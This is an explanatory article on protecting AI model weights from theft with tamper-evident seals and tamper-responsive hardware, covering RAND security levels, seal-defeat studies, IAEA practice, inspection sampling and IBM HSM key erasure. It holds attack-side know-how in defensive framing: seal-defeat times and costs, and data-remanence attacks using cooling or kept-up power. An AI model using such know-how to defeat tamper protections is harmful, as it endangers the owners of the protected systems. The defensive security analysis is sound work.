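# Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive hardware for storing and serving AI model weights

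## What would tamper-evident and tamper-responsive hardware protect, and from whom?

Tamper-evident hardware is built to leave a detectable trace when someone opens or alters it. Tamper-responsive hardware is built to sense an intrusion as it happens and destroy the secrets inside before the intruder can read them. Both have a long history in cryptographic equipment, nuclear inspectors' seals and nuclear weapons. Security specialists now propose them for the machines that store and run the most capable AI models, where the secret is a very large set of numbers called the weights.

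### Why a copy of the weights is enough

Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, which adjusts them over an enormous body of data until the model performs well. They hold nearly everything the developer paid for, so a thief who copies them gets the trained model without paying to train it. A 2024 study by the research organization RAND on protecting weights from theft put the storage for a leading model in the terabytes and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

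According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout that the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many employees know the architecture, an engineer could memorize it, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

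A developer that serves a model over a network can monitor queries, refuse some of them and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy of the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and weights, added that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training. The owner cannot recall the copy and may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place and the copy runs without contacting the owner's machines. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its references concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

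Weights can stay in one place, which helps the defender. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explained in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the methods behind a model are harder to contain because they sit in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A sealed machine can hold weights, but it does very little to protect a method that a researcher mentions in conversation.

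### From storage to use

The weights can be encrypted on disk, which makes the file useless without its key. The key is a short string of digits, so it is much easier to guard than terabytes of weights. Every copy has to be encrypted, though, and RAND warned that backups and leftover files from training often get less protection than the main copy. The weights can also stay encrypted while they move between buildings, over a network or on a physical drive.

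Weights are harder to protect during loading. In an AI server, an ordinary processor called the host runs the operating system and feeds data to the accelerators, the processors (such as GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic. If the host decrypts the weights, they sit unencrypted in its memory, where anyone who controls the host can read them. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would prevent the host from accessing the decrypted weights. The accelerator would hold its own keys and block the host from the relevant memory before decrypting the weights. It would then encrypt any outgoing data before restoring the host's access.

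The weights must be decrypted inside the accelerator because the chip needs their actual values to multiply them with the user's input. While the model is serving users, plaintext weights therefore sit in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory inside the chip's package, and pass through its compute cores. Large models are spread over many accelerators, and the draft standard requires hardware encryption on the links between them.

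Products on sale do not yet meet this design. Thiergart and colleagues noted that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the host processor to isolate memory and check code, and that vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection wherever plaintext exists, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, not only around the small component that stores the keys.

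### Resistance, evidence, detection, response

A single server in a locked steel case might hold encrypted weights on its disks and the key in a chip.

The lock and the steel provide *tamper resistance*, making it slow, expensive or difficult to get in. A thief with good tools and a night to work will still get in, and a skilled one may close the case again so that nobody notices.

A seal across the lid provides *tamper evidence* if nobody can open and reclose it without leaving a visible or measurable trace for a later inspection. The seal doesn't prevent intrusion, so it is useful only if an inspector comes, can tell the real seal from a good forgery, and finds the tampering while there is still time to limit the harm. If the intruder left an implant (hardware covertly added to copy data or send it out), finding it early may prevent most of the leak, but if the intruder took the weights,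 the owner learns of the loss only after it is complete.

A switch under the lid, wired to an alarm, adds *tamper detection*, which means sensing an intrusion while it is happening. This stops a theft only if the guards arrive before the thief finishes. If the thief needs five minutes and the guards need ten, the alarm does little more than record the time of the theft.

If the same switch is wired to a circuit that erases the key, the server has a *tamper response*, an automatic action on detection. Erasing keys or other secrets beyond recovery is called zeroization. A thief who lifts the lid then finds only unreadable data on the disks, even if no guard arrives in time. A jolt or a clumsy repair can also set off the response without an attack, which is called a false trip. An owner can keep a second copy of the key elsewhere in case this happens, but that copy needs the same protection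 as the first. RAND's list of measures for its highest security level rules out any alternative way of retrieving keys, which would make a false trip considerably more harmful.

Zeroizing the key makes the encrypted copies of the weights useless, but a server that is running a model also holds the weights in plaintext in its accelerators' memory. The tamper response must quickly clear that memory too.

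How to build this for AI hardware is mostly an open question. RAND recommended developing devices like a hardware security module (HSM), with an interface made for machine learning. An HSM is a sealed computer that stores cryptographic keys, uses them internally and erases them if attacked. Two years later, the draft standard requires "comprehensive tamper protection" for accelerators but lets each organization choose the mechanism based on its risk assessment, and says a response "may include" zeroization. It is more specific about inspection, listing X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and at intervals afterwards.

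### What an enclosure leaves open

An enclosure does not protect against attacks through a network connection that the operator permits. An intruder who steals an administrator's password or exploits a flaw in the serving software can copy the weights without opening the enclosure or breaking its seal. Some theft does not require a break-in. RAND cited researchers who used ordinary paid queries to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix. RAND cautioned that money spent securing one route does not make up for a gap in another.

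The draft standard guards against theft over the network by disconnecting the whole system from outside networks and using hardware to cap how fast data can leave the inner zone where the weights are. The cap works because weights are big. One terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to leave at one megabyte per second, and nearly four months at a tenth of that speed. But the cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive or tapping the memory inside the server, and tamper protection is supposed to cover those attacks.

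Interest in protections that do not assume flawless software has grown as AI systems have become better at finding software flaws. Thiergart reported in May 2025 that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to discover a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. People had thought this was a fairly high bar for a model. RAND had already assumed that leading states hold many such vulnerabilities in reserve. From its fourth security level upward, RAND stops trusting software assurances at critical points and wants the main assumptions built into hardware. A switch that erases a key works even if the server's operating system has a vulnerability. But accelerators depend on firmware, which is also software, and Thiergart and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change the firmware can turn off the other protections.

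### Five security levels

Whether a seal or an erasure circuit is good enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers by resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) for each group.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority targets |
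| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run over a hundred such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

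RAND describes the higher security levels more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely" stop the attackers it is meant for, while an SL5 system need only be one that "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. The roughly thirty experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

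In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at that time. A year later, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that SL5 facilities can be built now with proven technologies, if they only run finished models and the operator accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends beginning detailed design and prototyping, so the claim is based on an architecture rather than a facility that a capable attacker has tried to enter.

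In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 adversary operations as comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, state infrastructure, and access built up over decades. That budget is at least five times the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra. Spending that much makes sense in their main case, a laboratory close to automating AI research itself, where the model is worth more for the research it does in-house than for anything its owner could sell. The $1 billion figure also understates what such a state can use in one operation because, as RAND observed, agencies build their tools once and use them on many targets.

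Some of the thousand people could work in person rather than over a network. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* lists saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, and agents who recruit human sources, alongside hackers.

### Getting close to the machine

A close-access operation is an intelligence operation that puts a person or device near or inside the target equipment. RAND's experts disagreed far more about how feasible these operations are than about how feasible ordinary hacking is, partly because only a few actors carry them out and researchers seldom study them. Close-access operations take four broad forms, and tamper evidence and tamper response help more against some than others.

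Bribing a technician may be the cheapest way to attack the hardware. The technician need not know whom he is working for. RAND noted that a recruiter can pose as anyone, and that the employee may believe he is being paid to try out a demonstration product. Agencies can also threaten an employee, or train a candidate and wait for the company to hire him. A technician opens cases as part of his job, so a seal broken during a repair doesn't show whether he tampered with the hardware. He may also have the authority to switch off the sensors. The draft standard addresses this with a procedural rule that two authorized people must be present at all times in the rooms that house these systems.

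Covert entry means getting in without permission and without being noticed. Intruders posing as night cleaners once installed devices that record keystrokes on computers at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. Encryption alone is a poor defense against such implants, since they can stay in place until a legitimate user unlocks the data. Seals and sensors are most useful against covert entry because it depends on leaving no trace.

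Even a perfect seal doesn't protect against a part altered at the factory or in shipment, because the implant is already inside when the enclosure is closed. Thiergart and colleagues warned that whoever can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. They want chip makers to use anti-tamper techniques from the design stage onward, and buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery.

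Some attackers seize hardware openly. Robbers overpowered the guard at a Chicago data center and took servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years, and soldiers entered data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup. Seals do not deter attackers who do not care about being seen, and such attackers may outnumber the guards an alarm summons. Automatic erasure can still protect the weights if it finishes before the attackers reach the plaintext. It also has to work without the staff's consent, because the soldiers in Myanmar held resisting employees at gunpoint, and attackers could force an employee who can cancel the erasure to do so.

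## What can a seal prove?

An inspector's trust in an intact seal has to rest on much more than the seal itself. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) lists eight conditions that must all hold for a numbered seal to give effective protection. Half concern record-keeping, inspection, training and follow-up, and Appel warns that running such a programme is expensive and takes expertise.

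### How a seal works as a system

Suppose a technician closes a rack of accelerators and fits a seal with the number 70881. An intruder who replaced the seal would have to reproduce that number, so the manufacturer must never sell it twice, and erasing and reprinting it should leave a mark. The operator records which seal is on which rack and keeps the list where nobody with access to the racks can edit it. Some weeks later, an inspector checks the number against the list and looks for damage beyond the ordinary wear for that type of seal. Appel wrote that this inspection is useless unless the operator also has a rule for what happens if something is wrong. The rule needs to cover who takes the rack out of service, who examines it, and whether the owner must assume that the weights have been stolen.

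If all of this works, an intact seal is evidence that nobody opened that closure between the two dates. It does not show whether someone got in through the back of the rack, and it does not help against factory implants or dishonest repairs.

People who test seals say an attacker has *defeated* one by getting past it and leaving it or a copy in place so that the inspection finds nothing wrong. Tearing the seal off doesn't count. Johnston and Garcia (2002) pointed out in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that defeating a seal, unlike defeating a lock, is mostly about fooling people rather than beating hardware.

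### The main kinds of seal

An adhesive label carries a printed number and should leave glue behind in a visible pattern, often a word such as VOID, when somebody peels it off. Labels are cheap and fit almost anywhere. But server racks are steel cabinets, and Appel noted that a tape that works on cardboard may lift easily from a steel cabinet.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has used the metal cap seal since the 1960s. It is a copper and brass capsule about the size of a coin. The inspector threads a wire through a container's fastening and snaps a cap over the base to close the loop. Each seal has a number on it and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which the IAEA records before issuing it. Neither an intruder nor the inspector can see those markings from outside, so to check a seal the inspector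 has to remove it, fit a new one and take the old one back to headquarters for comparison.

A fibre-optic loop seal uses a light-carrying cable in place of the wire. The battery-powered version sends pulses of light round the loop and registers a break when a pulse fails to return. The unpowered version relies on a random pattern at the end of the fibre bundle. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) explains that the inspector photographs this end when fitting the seal and again at the inspection. If somebody has cut or replaced the bundle, the two photographs differ. Other designs use a random pattern in the body of the seal, such as swirled plastic. The pattern forms by chance during manufacture, so a forger cannot order a duplicate as he might with a serial number.

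Electronic seals monitor a loop or a sensor and record the time of each opening, which a label cannot do. The time helps inspectors tell an opening that needs explaining, such as one at 3 a.m., from one that may not, such as one during a scheduled repair. These seals also need a reader, a battery and software, all of which an intruder can attack. Johnston found that inspectors trusted the reader too much and accepted seals it passed despite obvious physical signs of tampering.

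### What happened when people attacked them

Most of the published evidence comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Teams that Roger Johnston led at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and later at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia (1996) reported defeating all 94 seal designs they studied, in 132 different ways. The designs included 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables, two unpowered fibre-optic seals and three electronic seals. One person could carry the tools, sometimes in a trouser pocket, and the more difficult attacks needed the hand skills of an average artist or artisan. A well-practised person working alone took 4.3 minutes on average, with attacks ranging from three seconds to just over two hours.

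By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs in detail and defeated all of them, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. The fastest attack on each seal took an average of 1.4 minutes, with a median of 43 seconds. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5 for the first attack and five cents for a repeat. Half of the successful attacks took 12 minutes or less to think up, though learning to do them well often took much longer.

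Expensive seals did hardly any better than cheap ones. Prices in the sample varied by a factor of 10,000, but Johnston, Warner and colleagues calculated in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) that an extra dollar spent on a seal added 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed to defeat it.

The times cover only the work at the seal, by people who had practised on samples. They exclude getting into the building, which may be the harder part in a guarded data center. They also do not measure how often a careful inspector would have caught the attack, because the team counted a defeat as successful if it would survive the inspection normally used for that seal.

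Johnston and Garcia partly addressed this problem by grading defeats by the inspection they could survive. Defeats in the lowest grade fool an inspector who follows the usual procedure. Those in the second survive an unusually careful look at the outside, and those in the third survive opening the seal and examining the inside. Defeats in the top grade survive the best available forensic methods. Johnston and Garcia put about 15% of 289 defeats in the top grade because they could not identify any technology that would reveal the attack. That is the attackers' own judgement, and they admitted that nobody can prove that no such technology exists.

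Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* gives results for the same 244 designs, so it adds no independent confirmation. The New Jersey work of Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, comes closer to independent confirmation. He was an expert witness in a lawsuit over the state's voting machines and, by his own account, an amateur at defeating seals.

The voting machines Appel examined from 2004 to 2008 had no seal on the cover over the chips that count the votes. They had a plastic strap on the cartridge that stores the results, and poll workers were supposed to write down its number when they removed it. They had written it down in half of a sample of 50 reports from the February 2008 primary. In November 2008, he and other observers watched five precincts close, and poll workers at two of them left the seals on the floor. No county clerk refused to certify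 an election because of missing numbers.

According to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*, New Jersey responded to Appel's criticism by adding more seals: three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a cap over a screw. The wire seal worked only if nobody could open its body and close it again cleanly. Appel did so in 50 seconds on his first attempt on a real machine. The tape was supposed to show the words OPEN and VOID when peeled, but he lifted it in two minutes without making them appear. Johnston's group found a way to replace the chips without removing the seals. The state abandoned those seals and proposed another set, which it never used in an election.

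Appel, who had much less experience, also reached this conclusion about seals in real use. His result concerns cheap seals and poll workers with two hours of general training, so it is weak evidence about a professional programme. He also pointed out that someone can throw an election into doubt by cutting the seals without touching a vote, a problem that better seals would not solve. In a data center, an insider who cut a few hundred seals would force the owner either to take those racks out of service or to keep running a model on machines that nobody can vouch for.

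### Why nuclear inspectors do not rely on seals alone

The IAEA has the largest professional sealing programme for which figures are public. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and carried out 3,136 inspections and other checks in the field. The seals go on nuclear material, critical equipment and the agency's own cameras and instruments. The agency has introduced a coin-sized seal that an inspector can check on a return visit.

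In nuclear safeguards, seals and cameras support material accountancy, which means measuring the nuclear material at a site and checking that the amounts match the records. Richter (2008) wrote in *Containment and Surveillance* that seals and cameras can only indicate that somebody may have diverted material. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they reduce how often inspectors need to repeat the measurements. A container that was full in March and has carried the same intact seal ever since is probably still full. Cameras cover periods when seals can't be used because the operator needs the equipment open, such as reactor refuelling, which the IAEA notes can take weeks.

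If a seal on nuclear material fails, inspectors can measure the material again. The owner of an AI model has no equivalent check, because copying the weights removes nothing. The owner can count the parts in a rack and X-ray them for implants, but if an intruder copied the weights and left nothing behind, no measurement of the rack or the weights will show whether a theft took place. Only camera footage or network logs might then confirm or dismiss the suspicion raised by a failed seal. This makes cameras more important for AI racks than for casks of spent fuel.

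It also matters who fits the seals. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a Sandia National Laboratories publication, considered a planned Swedish repository for spent fuel where someone would have to seal and unseal transport casks about once a day for decades. Having international inspectors do all of it would be a heavy burden, so the study looked at seals that the facility's operators could apply and remove themselves. A company that seals its own racks faces the same temptation to give the job to the technicians who repair them, but the seals are partly meant to detect tampering by a bribed technician.

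### How long would an altered rack go unnoticed?

Take a site with 1,000 sealed racks, one of which an intruder has altered. Each week an inspector checks 100 racks chosen at random, and she notices an altered seal half the time. The altered rack has a 10% chance of being in the week's sample, and she has a 50% chance of spotting it if it is, so the chance of discovery is 5% a week. If the chance stays the same every week, the average wait is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20 weeks. The general formula is

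mean delay in weeks = total racks ÷ (racks checked per week × share of altered seals noticed).

Discovery can take much longer than the average. The altered rack has a 36% chance of still being undiscovered after 20 weeks and a 7% chance after a year.

| Change | Chance of discovery per week | Mean delay | Seal checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 weeks | 5,200 |
| Inspector notices 90% | 9% | 11 weeks | 5,200 |
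| Inspector notices every altered seal | 10% | 10 weeks | 5,200 |
| 200 racks a week | 10% | 10 weeks | 10,400 |
| All 1,000 racks a week | 50% | 2 weeks | 52,000 |
| All 1,000 racks, every altered seal noticed | 100% | 1 week | 52,000 |

Checking more racks shortens the delay most. Checking every rack every week cuts it by a factor of ten, while better inspection can at best halve it, because the inspector already catches half of the altered racks checked. Weekly checks of every rack would total 52,000 a year, twice the number of seals that the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. But the racks stand side by side, so at five minutes each the work would take about 83 hours a week, or roughly two full-time inspectors. The delay can also be shortened without extra checks, by checking each rack once every ten weeks, in a new secret order each round. For a rack altered at the start of a round, this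 cuts the mean delay to 15.5 weeks.

All of this assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to detect tampering. If the inspector misses an altered seal because she is tired, she may well catch it next week, but if the forgery is too good for her method, she will miss it every week. Suppose a routine check cannot detect half of all alterations. Inspecting every rack weekly would then find the detectable half within a week and never find the rest, and only a better inspection method or a better seal would help. An informed intruder would choose an alteration that the check cannot detect. The 15% of defeats that Johnston and Garcia could find no way to detect are therefore more troubling than their share of the total implies, at least for seals with a known defeat of that kind.

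By the same numbers, one clean inspection proves little. An owner might believe there is a 1% chance that somebody has altered a particular rack. If an inspector who misses half of alterations then passes the rack, that chance falls only to about 0.5%.

Inspectors also raise false alarms. Johnston and Garcia described a trade-off in which inspectors who miss fewer altered seals tend to flag more intact ones. If the inspector in the example wrongly flags one intact seal in a hundred, she raises about one false alarm a week when she checks 100 racks and about ten when she checks them all. Somebody has to examine each flagged rack, and after a few months the staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

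Sampling works better against an intruder who needs many racks. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on how rival states could check each other's AI hardware, Cankaya argued that random checks can cheaply deter a cheat who must stay hidden, because a single slip exposes him. If the intruder in the example alters 20 racks instead of one, the chance of finding at least one rises from 5% to about 64% a week. An intruder who needs only one rack still faces just the 5% chance. Cankaya also worried about attribution, since a cheat who can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction has less to fear from being found. The value of a discovery also depends on how much the intruder has already taken.

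### Do training and random patterns change the result?

Professional seal users can reply that most of these failures came from poor use of the seals. Johnston agrees with much of this. He argued that a modest seal used with great care can do better than a sophisticated one used poorly, and his team found simple, cheap countermeasures for 60% of its attacks. Often these were changes in how people fit and inspect the seal. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive, and the team considered no countermeasure feasible for the remaining 13% or so.

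One of Johnston's experiments shows why a reference sample matters. His team forged ancient clay seal impressions using materials available thousands of years ago and asked volunteers to pick out the fakes. The volunteers, who weren't told what to look for, were wrong nearly a third of the time and called far too many impressions fake. Yet the forgeries were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals because the casts had shrunk as they dried. An inspector who knew this and had a genuine impression to measure against could have caught them with a ruler. Johnston noted that most modern inspectors don't get a genuine seal for comparison either.

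General expertise does not seem to be enough to detect tampering. At a conference on security seals, 72 tamper-detection experts tried to tell which food and drug packages a student had tampered with, and did no better than random guessing. Johnston and colleagues recommend much more specific training on the weaknesses of the particular seal, with many samples of attacked seals and a lot of practice. Avi Rubin, a computer security expert whom Appel quotes in Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*, played with one kind of tamper tape until he thought he could tell a lifted piece from an untouched one "with great effort and concentration". He did not see election workers take that kind of care, and an inspector who checks hundreds of racks a week may not either.

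A random pattern makes a seal much harder to counterfeit, and counterfeiting was one of the easier attacks in the Los Alamos work. But the pattern does little against several of the ten categories into which Johnston sorted most attacks. An intruder may still be able to open the seal without damaging the pattern, weaken the seal before installation, get an insider to install it badly, or change the stored record. The samples included fibre-optic seals and seals in use for safeguards, and all of them failed. The published averages combine these with plastic straps, so they do not show how much longer seals with random patterns took to defeat.

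The best test of the claim that professionals do much better would be a blind trial, in which trained inspectors examine a mixture of attacked and untouched seals under normal working conditions. Johnston and Garcia wrote that sponsors are rarely willing to pay for thorough blind trials, and that managers tend to send their best inspectors to experiments, where everyone is on high alert. The claim is therefore plausible but poorly measured. It also has to hold against a stronger attacker than the one in these studies, who was a single person with simple tools. Cankaya considers full assurance against a highly capable adversary unlikely in the near future, if ever, and wants cameras, sensors or guards around the hardware as well.

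Johnston proposed changing what the seal stores. An ordinary seal has to keep the evidence of an opening until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to repair it or swap in a copy. His "anti-evidence" seals start with a secret and erase it the moment they detect an opening, so the intruder has nothing to repair, and a copy of the hardware is useless without the secret. One prototype, built with less than $8 of parts, sat inside the container and produced a new two-letter code every minute from a secret key. After an opening, it erased the key and displayed the time and the code for that minute. An intruder then had a 1 in 169 chance of guessing the code for the inspector's later visit. A longer secret would make a correct guess far less likely.

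This design also makes it harder for an inspector to skip the check, because she must report a code she doesn't know in advance. However, its inventors assessed it themselves, and an intruder can still defeat it by reaching the contents without setting off a sensor. It also depends on a battery. The prototype erases its secret when the voltage drops too far, because Johnston and colleagues found that no electronic seal can reliably tell a failing battery from an attack.

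## How does a hardware security module detect an intrusion and erase its keys?

A hardware security module (HSM) erases its own keys when it senses an intrusion, so unlike a seal, it does not depend on an inspector. IBM has sold a well-documented line of such modules since 1997, beginning with the 4758, a small computer on a plug-in card. Smith and Weingart (1999), in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor*, explained that its designers did not rely on tamper evidence because they feared an attacker could open the card, change it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The person who unpacks the card may also be the attacker, who would be unlikely to report the tampering.

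### From the shield to the key memory

The outermost layer of the 4758 is a grounded shield that blocks electrical interference and weakens the signals an eavesdropper might pick up. The potting, a compound that sets solid around the electronics, lies under the shield. The main intrusion sensor, a mesh of conducting lines on flexible sheets, is embedded in the potting. IBM's engineers wrapped several layers of mesh around the card and brought the only cable out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left a hole.

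A monitoring circuit continuously checks the lines. It trips if a line breaks, touches another line or changes conductivity, and it detects contact between layers. The lines contain no metal and closely resemble the potting, so they are hard to find, and anything that removes the potting is likely to damage them too.

Layering multiplies the attacker's difficulty if the layers are independent. An attacker with a one in ten chance of getting through each layer undetected would then have a one in a thousand chance of getting through three. His chances are better if a technique that defeats one layer also defeats the next, which may well happen. However, as Smith and Weingart noted, the layers he has already passed can still trip while he works on the others.

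The mesh encloses a processor, its working memory, some flash memory and a small amount of static memory for the secrets. Static memory keeps its contents reliably only while it has power. A battery powers this memory and the monitoring circuit whenever the host computer is off, so the card can still respond to tampering in a warehouse or a truck.

When the monitoring circuit trips, a switch connects the key memory's power supply to ground. The circuit also isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current entering through them could preserve the contents. It then holds the processor in reset. The erasure works even if the attacker has already disabled the processor.

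An attacker might change the card's operating conditions instead of attacking the mesh. Low temperatures and ionizing radiation can make static memory retain data after it loses power, so the 4758 erases its keys if it gets too cold or detects significant radiation. Abnormal voltages and irregular clock signals can make a processor malfunction and skip a security check. The card therefore generates its own internal clock signals, stops when the voltage is too low, and erases its keys when the voltage is too high.

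The current model, the 4770, works the same way. IBM (2023) listed the card's thresholds in a security policy, the public document that describes a certified module. The card stops operating until a mild abnormality passes, but it erases its keys if the abnormality is severe.

| Condition | Card stops, keys survive | Card erases its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
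| High temperature | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| Low voltage | 5 V supply below 4.76 V | Battery below 2.4 V |
| High voltage | 5 V supply above 5.89 V | 5 V supply above 6.28 V, or 3.3 V supply or battery above 4.2 V |
| Penetration of the mesh | | Immediately |

A very rapid temperature change also triggers erasure of the keys. The card never works again after any erasure, because its startup code needs the lost secrets. Administrators may first notice the erasure when the card fails to start. IBM recommends comparing the type of tamper event the card reports with other logs.

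### The race from first contact

The design protects the key if

time to detect + time to erase < time to attack.

The time to detect runs from the first change the sensors could register until the circuit trips. The time to erase runs from then until nobody can recover the key, which may be some time after the power goes off. The time to attack runs from the same first change until the attacker reads the key. Earlier preparation, such as practising on other cards or slowly removing potting, does not count, however long it takes.

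According to IBM, the 4770 clears its key memory in less than a millisecond. Assume that detection takes 10 milliseconds and that an exceptionally fast attacker with a purpose-built tool needs one second to get from the mesh to the key. Detection and erasure together then take less than 11 milliseconds, so the card erases the key more than 989 milliseconds before the attacker can reach it. The card would still erase the key in time if detection took fifty times as long.

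With a margin this large, an attacker gains little by working faster. It is more effective to keep the sensors from registering anything, because the module then never detects the intrusion and the speed of the erasure doesn't matter. The attacker can also try to make the erasure fail or take much longer, for example by exploiting the way static memory loses its data.

### Memory that outlasts its power supply

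When static memory loses power, its contents fade over a period that depends on the chip, the temperature and how the power was removed. Engineers call this data remanence. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, measured it in eight types of chip made between 1987 and 2000. He filled each chip with ones or zeros, removed the power, waited, restored the power and counted the bits that had survived. He did this once with the power pin grounded and once with it unconnected.

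At room temperature, the retention time ranged from 12 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds with the pin grounded, and from 37 milliseconds to 13.1 seconds with it unconnected. In the example above, detection still takes 10 milliseconds and the attacker still needs one second. If the card relied only on removing the power, the choice of memory chip would determine whether the keys disappeared in time.

| Chip | Power pin | Retention | Detection plus retention | Faster than a one-second attack? |
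|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC D4364C | Grounded | 0.012 s | 0.022 s | Yes |
| NEC D4364C | Unconnected | 0.037 s | 0.047 s | Yes |
| Samsung K6T0808 | Grounded | 1.366 s | 1.376 s | No |
| Toshiba TC5564 | Grounded | 3.519 s | 3.529 s | No |
| Toshiba TC5564 | Unconnected | 13.100 s | 13.110 s | No |

Grounding the pin made every chip lose its data faster, but the slowest chips still took too long. The chips that drew the least standby current generally held their data longest. This is a problem for designers, because a low-current chip is also the natural choice for memory that must run on a battery for years.

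Cooling a memory chip makes it retain data longer after power is cut. Designers had learned in the 1980s that retention time began to rise at about −20 °C, so some devices treat any lower temperature as an attack. Skorobogatov found that this threshold was no longer safe, because several chips kept their data for dangerously long periods above −20 °C. The temperature needed to keep 80% of the data for a minute varied widely between chips, and for some it was −50 °C or below. He also wrote that other chips kept data for a minute at room temperature, but the longest time in his room-temperature table is 13.1 seconds. *Hardware Security*, a poster by Skorobogatov, reports retention times of up to ten hours in the same series of experiments.

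Those chips are now old, but the effect persists. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, measured almost complete retention for up to 600 milliseconds at −25 °C. An attacker can also try to keep the memory powered, which requires no cooling. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes such an attack on memory inside ordinary processors. It works because different parts of the chip have separate power supplies.

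The attacker does not need a perfect copy of the key either. Suppose 13 bits of a recovered 128-bit key are wrong and the attacker doesn't know which. Skorobogatov calculated that there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose the 13 bits, and that 10,000 computers each testing a billion keys a second would try them all in six hours. With 25 bits wrong, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁶ possibilities. Skorobogatov estimated that this search would take more than a million years even with a hundred times the computing power, although his own figures give about 8,000 years. He concluded that at least 20% of the memory cells must change before a 128-bit key is safe. A longer key makes the search much harder, because a 256-bit key with a tenth of its bits wrong leaves about 2¹¹⁸ possibilities, compared with 2⁵⁸ for a 128-bit key.

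Designers can shorten retention by choosing the chip carefully. Skorobogatov recommended testing samples before use, then measuring the standby current of every chip in a batch, which is quicker than testing retention and identifies unusual chips. A different kind of remanence arises when a memory cell holds the same value for years, which leaves a lasting imprint. The 4758's software counters this by inverting the stored bits from time to time.

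A better remedy is to overwrite the key while the memory still has power. The 4770 overwrites the contents with zeros or random values, whereas the 4758 relied on grounding the power supply. This may explain why IBM can set the low-temperature trip as low as −38 °C. At −30 °C the card has stopped working but still holds its keys, so their security depends on the overwriting rather than on how fast the data would fade.

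### Why the module erases a key and not the data

Overwriting a key is fast only because the key is small (32 bytes for a 256-bit key). Overwriting two terabytes of model weights on drives that can write five gigabytes a second would take 400 seconds, and an intruder could stop the process by cutting the power. Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is particularly unsuitable for data that must be erased quickly, because it erases slowly and only in whole sectors.

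HSMs use a key hierarchy to avoid having to erase large amounts of data. The module uses a master key to encrypt other keys, and those keys encrypt the data. The master key exists unencrypted only in the erasable memory. The encrypted keys and data can sit on ordinary disks, and anyone may copy them. Once the module erases the 32-byte master key, nobody can decrypt the other keys, so every copy of the data is unreadable, even if the data takes up two terabytes.

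In the 4770, the erasable memory holds the keys that encrypt both the card's file system and the private key the card uses to prove its identity. The encrypted private key is stored in flash. Users' keys leave the card encrypted and are stored on the host computer until they are needed.

Erasing the keys does not help if the attacker already has the master key or one of the keys below it. Smith and Weingart listed further conditions: the keys must have been secret when they were created, the device must have been genuine and untouched at that moment, and the cryptography must not have weakened since. The 4758 keeps its keys secret at creation by generating them inside the mesh with a hardware random number generator. IBM does this as the last step of manufacture, so a card can already respond to tampering when it leaves the factory.

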